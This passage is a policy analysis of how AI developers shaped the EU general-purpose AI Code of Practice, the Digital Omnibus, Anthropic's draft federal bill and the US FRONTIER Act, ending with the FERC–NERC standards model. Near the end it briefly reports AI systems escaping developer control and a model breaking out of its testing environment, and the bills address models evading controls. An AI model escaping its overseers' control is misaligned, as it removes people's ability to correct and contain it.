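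Companies mostly failed to get what they wanted on outside testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to make all outside assessment optional. It argued that the AI Act allows internal or external testing and that qualified assessors were scarce. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, thought the third draft was considerably weaker than the first but welcomed its tighter limits on exemptions from outside assessment.

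In the final text, a developer that uses no outside evaluator must explain to the AI Office which of two exceptions applies. It must also normally give outside evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This access duty is more specific than the one in the first draft, which required access for testing after release only "as appropriate".

The same submission proposed making near-miss reporting voluntary. The final duty is much narrower than the one in the first draft, because a developer has to report near misses only as part of a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident. A near miss can still oblige a developer to reassess its framework or update its report on a model. Suppose a safeguard stops a model at the last moment from helping someone disable a hospital's computers. The developer might not have to file an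 incident report, but it might have to reconsider whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Copyright caused the most conflict, according to one of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making them demonstrate compliance. The third draft replaced several firm duties with "reasonable efforts". UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) lists the main copyright measures in the final chapter, and none of them covers third-party data sets. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. A technology industry association complained that the final rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs were worse than before.

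### Access to the drafters

Model providers met with the chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 15 US companies made up nearly half the invitation list, and that about 350 other organizations had no access. In the larger meetings, civil society groups submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but could not unmute themselves or write comments. They had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

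In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the membership as a whole, but developers had a channel that most other participants lacked.

A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels, Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states but mentioned only a plan to invite civil society and other businesses to additional ones.

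There is a reasonable case for hearing from providers separately, since they know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. Civil society groups also had a place in the process, which the Act did not guarantee them. But the minutes of the provider workshops would have been easy to share, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them.

The consultants who supported the AI Office also had commercial ties to the companies. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of a research institute in the same consortium. According to insiders, the consortium reviewed or summarized written submissions for the drafters. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The investigators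 did not identify any submission that the consultants had misrepresented.

Access to the drafting became more unequal near the end. Five members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute and the rules on risk to be weakened, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament was not consulted on the changes.

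The published texts are consistent with the complaint about transparency. The first draft would have made developers publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". If the providers did comment on a text that other participants had not seen, this stage resembled a pre-agreement, because the Commission and the Board later assessed the code as a whole. But the providers had no formal right to delay the text, and industry groups still objected to it when it was published.

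### What a comparison of drafts can prove

The drafts show when the wording changed and in which direction. The lobbying papers show that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to request one of the changes before it was made. This is strong evidence that the companies had coordinated or copied from a common source, but much weaker evidence that their request persuaded the chairs.

The chairs might have moved discrimination off the list even without lobbying, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older or simpler models can also discriminate against job applicants. In a statement with the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models, and said they had faced "challenging legal constraints".

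A fair comparison must also include requests that failed. The submission in the German register included requests to drop a separate assessment of each model's risk plans early in development and to remove harmful manipulation from the list of systemic risks. The assessment is gone from the final text, but the drafters kept harmful manipulation on the list. Counting only the first request would make the industry look more powerful than it was. Adding up successes and failures would also mislead, because a company may care more about one burdensome duty than about five minor ones.

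The first draft is also an imperfect baseline. The chairs called it provisional and high-level, and attached open questions to many of its measures. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that feedback they had included might not stay in later drafts, and that they might not yet have gotten to the passages they had left unchanged. The chairs may therefore never have settled on some of the measures that later disappeared.

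The drafts don't show any concessions the chairs made before they started writing. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". If so, the chairs may have left some measures out of every draft because they expected the companies to reject them, just as a veto can deter proposals without being used.

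### The power not to sign

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a researcher, argued that some in the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, so companies could dilute it by threatening not to sign (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). They wrote to persuade the Commission to resist this pressure, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described it too.

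Meta carried out the threat not to sign the code. It announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text was final, and confirmed it on July 18. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the code anyway. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Most of the other leading Western developers signed. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Any of them can withdraw at any time.

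A veto would have let Meta stop the code for everyone. By refusing to sign, Meta removed only itself, and it still has to obey the Act. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission (2025) set out what a company in that position should expect:

- It must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one.
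- It may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.
- It does not have the benefit of the Commission's promise to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

In the first year, until August 2, 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can now fine model providers that breach their duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

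Refusing to sign is therefore an effective threat mainly if the Commission needs the company's signature more than the company needs the code. A small provider's refusal makes little difference to anyone else. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all refused together, the AI Office would have had to examine three separate ways of complying, and the code would have lost much of its purpose. But each had a reason to sign if the others refused, because it would then have faced less paperwork than its rivals.

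Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its own power. At the time, it could have given the code general validity through an implementing act, which would have made the code the official way to assess compliance even for companies that had not signed it. They also expected US courts to treat failure to follow the code as evidence of negligence, though they cited no case in which a court had done so.

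The amended Article 56 no longer lets the Commission give a code general validity. The Commission can still set common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but it can't simply extend an adequate code to a company that has refused it. Refusing is now somewhat less risky than it was when Meta refused to sign.

### How the code can change

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. It may facilitate an earlier update if the technology or the risks change. The Commission will invite the signatories to sign any new text.

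Signing one version of the code therefore does not bind a company to later updates. If the AI Office wanted to raise the standard for outside testing from 6 to 8 on the strictness scale, a signatory could decline the new version, just as it could have declined the old one. The Commission's answers do not specify how long the older version would still count as proof of compliance. A signatory that declined the update could keep the existing rule for itself for years if the older version stayed valid that long, but would lose the benefits of the code if it stopped counting at once.

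The chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission adopted the two-year interval, but its published procedure has no emergency update that would bind a signatory without a new signature.

The AI Office can change what the code requires in practice by issuing guidance, which does not need developers' signatures. Signatories to the safety chapter accept that they must interpret its measures together with the Office's guidance on the Act and in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer would therefore struggle to defend an interpretation that satisfies the wording but leaves a serious risk in place.

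Developers have some discretion under the code, because each signatory defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and justifies it to the AI Office. Many duties also refer to the "state of the art", which depends partly on what the leading developers already do. If they adopt better tests, the standard rises without an amendment. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision.

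### The Signatory Taskforce

Much of the argument over the code's meaning now takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office announced in early February 2026. The AI Office chairs it, and most signatories have joined. A document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and member list.

The AI Office must convene the Taskforce at least once a year and can call more meetings on its own initiative or at members' request, according to Werner (2026) in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*. Members discuss how to apply the code and may comment on guidance documents, but their comments do not replace formal public consultations. The Taskforce may gather views from outsiders. The AI Office registers the meetings and publishes summaries that leave out commercially confidential information.

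These rules give signatories a right to be consulted and a way to get a meeting, but no vote on the code or on the AI Office's guidance. The arrangement still favours companies over outside groups, because signatories can explain why a measure is impractical before the AI Office publishes a draft for everyone else. Yackee's study of US agencies found that those who made such early private contacts were more likely to get the change they wanted.

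The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on July 17, 2026, so it has met far more often than its rules require. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that participants discussed how developers monitor models after release and what they must disclose about the web crawlers that collect training data. They also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses like the one in OpenAI's framework, which let a developer adjust its safety approach if rivals release potentially unsafe models.

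The AI Office told the members that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is stricter than a developer would probably choose for itself. The code lets a signatory proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with no general exception for falling behind a competitor. The published accounts do not record how the companies responded or whether any changed its framework.

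The episode suggests that companies can use the Taskforce to shape the guidance, and that the AI Office can use it to warn them about their frameworks before it considers a fine. How well this works depends on whether the Office knows enough to challenge what companies tell it. In 2025, the chairs doubted that the Office had enough people and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also wanted a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because they thought nobody at the Office had time to.

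### Changing the AI Act itself

A developer that dislikes a duty in the AI Act can't escape it by refusing to sign the code. Removing the duty requires amending the Act, and only the Commission may propose an amendment. The European Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can decline if it gives its reasons. Once the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council can change its text, and both must approve it. The Commission therefore has strong control over whether a proposal is made, but much less control over the proposal itself than the setter in a closed-rule model, where others can only accept or reject what the setter proposes.

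In July 2025, technology businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, but it refused. On November 19, it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would postpone several duties. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* links the proposal to growing pressure from business and lobby groups.

The main delay applied to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to assess credit. The table compares the Act's original dates with those in the proposal and the final law.

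| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | Duties from August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2028 |
| AI systems that create non-consensual intimate material | No specific ban | No new ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
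| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | From August 2, 2026 | No change | No change |

Businesses got the postponement of the high-risk duties, but frontier developers' main duties as model providers stayed on schedule. The final law also gave the AI Office, which supervises those developers, more enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

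The sequence of request, refusal and proposal is consistent with industry pressure changing the Commission's mind, but the Commission also had other reasons. It had made competitiveness a priority and was under pressure from the US government over its digital rules. Preparations for the high-risk duties were also running late. The Commission missed its legal deadline of February 2, 2026, for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so companies would have had little time to use them before August.

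That August date also affected the bargaining. If the Parliament and the Council had failed to agree in time, the original duties would have started to apply. Anyone content with the original dates could afford to wait, while supporters of a delay needed a deal. This may help explain why the final law contains new bans as well as later deadlines. It also shows a risk in persuading a gatekeeper to reopen a law, since other parties can then add provisions the company never asked for.

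Negotiators had expected an agreement in late April 2026, but disagreements over products already covered by EU safety law delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May, according to Buza and Giardini's *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes between that trilogue text and the final law as mainly technical. The formal votes ratified what the negotiators had settled, which is consistent with the third view.

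The Council gave its final approval on June 29, and the law took effect on July 27, six days before the original high-risk deadline. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the law added two prohibited practices. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, a year before the first of the postponed high-risk duties. A company that wants to postpone those duties again would first have to persuade the Commission to make another proposal.

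## Does drafting a bill give a developer control of the law?

Developers have no formal role in the US Congress. A company can write every word of a bill, but only a member can introduce it, and most bills go no further than the committees that receive them. A bill that does advance must pass the House and the Senate and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Congress is a good place to test whether whoever supplies the text of a bill controls the law. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. Anthropic published its own framework eight days later and then turned it into a bill.

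### How Anthropic's draft reached Congress

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement reproduced by thezvi that policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as legislation. He said Anthropic therefore shared a draft with a few congressional offices already working on the subject. This is close to what Hall and Deardorff called a legislative subsidy.

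Politico revealed the draft on October 16, 2026, citing three people who knew about the effort, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other department or official could suspend one.

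Independent evaluators would register with the department and assess developers periodically. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act covers those subjects. Federal law would instead require developers to write safety frameworks, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents.

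### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Cimino argued that a court can act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace hazards, and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. The thresholds came directly from California law. On preemption, he said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also limit regulation, so a company that wanted a federal law had to address their concerns.

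Anthropic had recent experience of a government shutdown of its models. Restrictions under US export controls halted access to two of them on June 12, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main House bill. In comments collected by thezvi, he said that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a disfavoured company. The journalist Kelsey Piper was less sympathetic, concluding that Anthropic's policy was driven more by fear of a sudden order to stop than by the dangers the company describes.

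But the June shutdown doesn't fully explain the draft. Cimino said the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers, so the draft might not have prevented another shutdown.

Most of the published criticism came from people who wanted a stronger bill. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought passing it would leave the public less protected than it is under existing law. To suspend a model, the department would have to show in detail why nothing less would prevent a catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Another clause seemed intended to stop states from suspending a model to protect their own residents. That clause could matter soon, because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

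Anthropic had written in June that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in the company's framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, applied that standard to the draft. He argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state law, so it should not preempt anything.

The wording supports him on at least one point. In June, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October, the risk also had to be imminent.

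Other opponents think such rules go too far. In February 2026, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Anthropic's draft would impose similar duties nationally and add outside evaluators. Preempting state rules may make these duties more acceptable to people who dislike state rules, but it was also one of the main reasons safety advocates rejected the draft.

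Within days of the leak, Cimino promised that Anthropic would revise the draft to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic was also considering stricter incident reporting and ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, and was open to discussing the thresholds. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that any member of Congress had introduced the original or a revised draft.

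### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), gives federal officials much more power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The table compares Anthropic's draft with the bill text that Trahan's office published.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
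|---|---|---|
| Who writes later rules? | Congress, for almost everything | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, within limits set by Congress |
| Who admits evaluators? | They register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | The Under Secretary licenses those that assess the largest developers |
| Who hires evaluators? | The developer | The developer |
| Who can stop a model? | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards |
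| How much harm must the model threaten? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same amounts, but from a longer list of causes |
| What happens to state law? | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | States can't impose new obligations on developers in the same three areas |

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's thresholds therefore also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones objected that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The House bill has the same gap, although it also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

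#### Stopping a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order to suspend a model takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order on March 1 after deciding that the danger leaves no time for advance notice. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the Secretary has issued a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Courts can hear only constitutional claims against the provisional order until there is a final one.

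Under Anthropic's draft, the same model would stay in use until a judge suspended it. Before a court rules, the House bill's default limits the damage if the Secretary is right about the danger, while Anthropic's protects the developer if the Secretary is wrong or acting for political reasons.

thezvi prefers to stop the model first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that in workplace safety cases, which Cimino had used as a comparison, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the other side first.

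The House bill has some protections against abuse. After issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger has passed. A second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. But the Secretary chooses who conducts the developer's hearing, so there is no independent check in the first weeks.

#### Who can change the rules later

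Congress can write a requirement into a statute or give an agency the power to set it by rule. If the requirement is in the statute, only members of Congress can propose a change, and the change needs the same approvals as any other bill. If the agency sets the requirement, it can both propose and approve changes, within the limits of the statute.

Suppose the minimum standard for safety frameworks is 5 on the strictness scale, and new evidence suggests it should be 7. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could propose 7, take public comments and adopt the new standard. Developers could comment, and could sue if the rule went beyond the statute. Under Anthropic's draft, which Bullock described as having almost no rulemaking, raising the standard to 7 would probably require a new act of Congress. A developer content with 5 would need to persuade only one committee, one chamber or the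 president to stop the change.

An Under Secretary who preferred 3 could also use the same rulemaking procedure to lower the standard, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The House bill limits this risk by listing nine subjects that the rules must address, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The Under Secretary could require less on each subject but could not omit any of them.

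The bill makes it easier to exempt developers than to add them. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Under Secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. A developer slightly above the threshold could ask the agency to raise it. If a more efficient technique made a model trained with 10^25 operations just as dangerous, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

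Developers would still write and amend their own frameworks. As under SB 53, they would have 30 days to publish a justification for a material change. But the Under Secretary would define which changes are material, so a developer could not avoid publishing a justification by defining "material" narrowly.

#### Who checks the evaluators

Developers would hire their own evaluators under both bills, which would give evaluators a reason to please them. Bullock thinks that without licences, evaluators will compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act limits this competition for the largest developers, which must hire an organization licensed by the Under Secretary and get a report from it at least every six months. The evaluator sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

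The Under Secretary must also revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. However, the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be careful.

The evaluator can recommend changes to a developer's framework, and the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The bill itself does not require the developer to accept the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. Bullock thought Anthropic's draft was better in two respects, because it specified that evaluators work on a continuing basis and gave them better access to information.

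### Preemption

For some time, the technology industry has wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

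Companies say they want consistent rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that states could define AI products differently and that the cost of following inconsistent rules falls hardest on small businesses. At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said Congress should match the strongest state protections.

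Federal preemption can set a ceiling or a floor on state rules. Suppose one state's rule has a strictness of 3, another's has a strictness of 7, and Congress sets a federal rule at 5. Under a ceiling, neither state can require more than 5 of developers, so the stricter state's protection falls from 7 to 5. Under a floor, the stricter state keeps its 7 and the other rises to 5. A developer that operates nationally might follow the stricter rule everywhere, so a floor gives it much less relief than a ceiling.

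The FRONTIER Act as introduced comes closer to a ceiling, because states could not make stricter rules in the three areas it covers. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, set conditions for their own purchases and apply general laws. Their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rule by suing over breaches of its duties, and could ask to receive incident reports.

The bill is less clear about existing state laws. Under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The word "enforce" suggests that the clause covers existing laws, while "new" could be read to spare them. The sponsors' earlier draft caused similar confusion. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which critics thought was hard to distinguish from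 eliminating them. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the Illinois law as one the draft would not override.

The preemption clause also has no delayed start, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The licensed evaluations would start later still, because the Under Secretary would first have to write rules and license an evaluator. If the clause covers existing laws, California could be unable to enforce much of SB 53 for a year before the federal duties began. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of the same gap in its analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, because Congress can preempt state law immediately while evaluation methods and qualified assessors take years to develop.

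### From the June draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER Act began as one part of a larger proposal. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and asked for comments. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not how people use them.

The Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Labour unions and consumer groups objected to preemption. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

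The draft's size was also an obstacle, because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split up the draft for this reason. In July, the House Science Committee passed eleven of the resulting bills, on subjects such as research and training. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

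The sponsors changed those rules considerably before introducing them.

| Provision | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | No new state laws on developing AI models, for three years | No new state obligations on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, with no end date |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
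| Who needs a licensed evaluator | The same companies | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

These changes did not all favour one side. Preemption became permanent but narrower. The June draft would have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Trahan's office. The July version probably would not, because it covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. Incident reports would be due sooner, and a new developer with heavy spending but little revenue would now need a framework, but fewer companies would need a licensed evaluator.

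Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited the changes to researchers, experts and civil society advocates, according to Representative Obernolte's office. The sponsors had published the draft, so critics could respond before anyone introduced a bill. New York's negotiators, by contrast, settled the RAISE Act's final terms in private.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a House vote in December. But on November 3, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, so Trahan could wait for a House in which her party would control the committees and the agenda.

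On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that turned the preemption clause into a floor, so state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to proceed without him.

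The summary does not appear to settle how the floor would apply to a state law that requires incident reports within 24 hours but covers fewer types of incident than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective". Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

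In early December 2026, the July version was still in committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two committees on July 23 as the latest action. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### How much did developers influence the bills?

Anthropic's draft overlaps heavily with the FRONTIER Act, but this is poor evidence that Anthropic shaped the House bill. The sponsors introduced the bill almost three months before Politico revealed the draft, and thezvi described the draft as the House bill with changes in both directions. Anthropic probably based its draft at least partly on the House bill. Anyone who finds matching passages in a later federal law would have to check which text contained them first.

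Anthropic's draft may still have affected the debate. A finished text gives negotiators something specific to amend, and thezvi worried that this one would become a template or anchor. It could also make the FRONTIER Act look demanding, when many safety advocates considered that bill a compromise. But the draft's first visible effect was that Anthropic had to defend it and promised to strengthen it. A month later, Trahan moved preemption in the opposite direction from the draft.

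The elections probably contributed to that change, since a Democratic majority made Republican support less important in the House, but there were other possible causes. Opposition to preemption was strong long before November, and AI systems had escaped their developers' control that summer. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited a model that had broken out of its testing environment in the week the sponsors introduced the bill. Trahan also chose to revise the bill, and another sponsor might have left the July text unchanged to keep Obernolte's support.

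The evidence that a developer delayed a Senate bill is somewhat better. In July, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on catastrophic AI risks when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk, which cites sources who spoke to Punchbowl. If this account is accurate, Anthropic had an informal veto, at least for a time, because the senators preferred to wait for its support when they could have gone ahead without it. By September they were working on the bill again, and AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished draft, according to Semafor.

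In September, Anthropic supported a Massachusetts AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, so it isn't simply trying to escape state rules. A company might support strict state laws because it wants strict rules everywhere, or because such laws make a federal replacement more attractive to its competitors. Anthropic's public positions don't show which motive matters more.

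The new majorities can bring a stronger bill to a vote but can't enact it alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56, would need at least four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Legislators who want a law before 2029 may therefore have to accept weaker terms than most of them prefer.

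If Congress passes nothing, SB 53 will stay in force and the RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. In California in 2024, by contrast, the veto of SB 1047 left developers with no state law of this kind. A developer that mainly wants relief from state rules therefore now needs Congress to act, while one that mainly fears a federal power to stop its models can benefit from deadlock even if it drafted no bill.

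## When industry proposes and a government approves

Congress has given some industries a formal right, which AI developers lack, to propose the binding rules they must follow. A federal agency then decides whether each proposal takes effect. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a similar system for AI, with an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The body would start with voluntary reviews of new models, which could later become a condition of selling them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency that could block a release itself, as the aviation regulator can ground a plane.

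The investor David Sacks dismissed Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That reply doesn't settle who should write the rules. An agency with the power to approve rules can still end up with weak ones if the industry writes every proposal.

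### How electricity standards become law

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the US power grid but does not write the standards for it. A private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), does that. The procedure comes partly from NERC's own rules and partly from a 2005 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*:

1. A team made up largely of industry volunteers drafts a standard. Power companies and other interested parties comment on it and vote, and it normally needs about two-thirds support.
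2. NERC files the standard with FERC.
3. FERC may approve the standard if it is reasonable, fair and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves any part, it must send the standard back. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.
4. An approved standard binds the companies that use, own or operate the grid, and either body can penalize violations.

FERC can also order NERC to submit a new or revised standard on a "specific matter". This takes away the industry's power to keep a subject off the agenda by proposing nothing, though NERC still writes the text.

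Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. One Senate proposal would have let FERC set the standards itself. Senator Craig Thomas objected that the work was very technical and would take a large staff, and that a US agency should not set rules for a grid that extends into Canada and Mexico. Moot (2010) recounts in *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* that Congress sided with Thomas.

FERC and NERC soon clashed. When FERC reviewed NERC's first large set of standards in 2007, it ordered hundreds of changes. In March 2010 it complained that industry voters could reject a standard simply because they disagreed with FERC's order. FERC later wrote that this had happened with one standard, and told NERC to change its voting rules.

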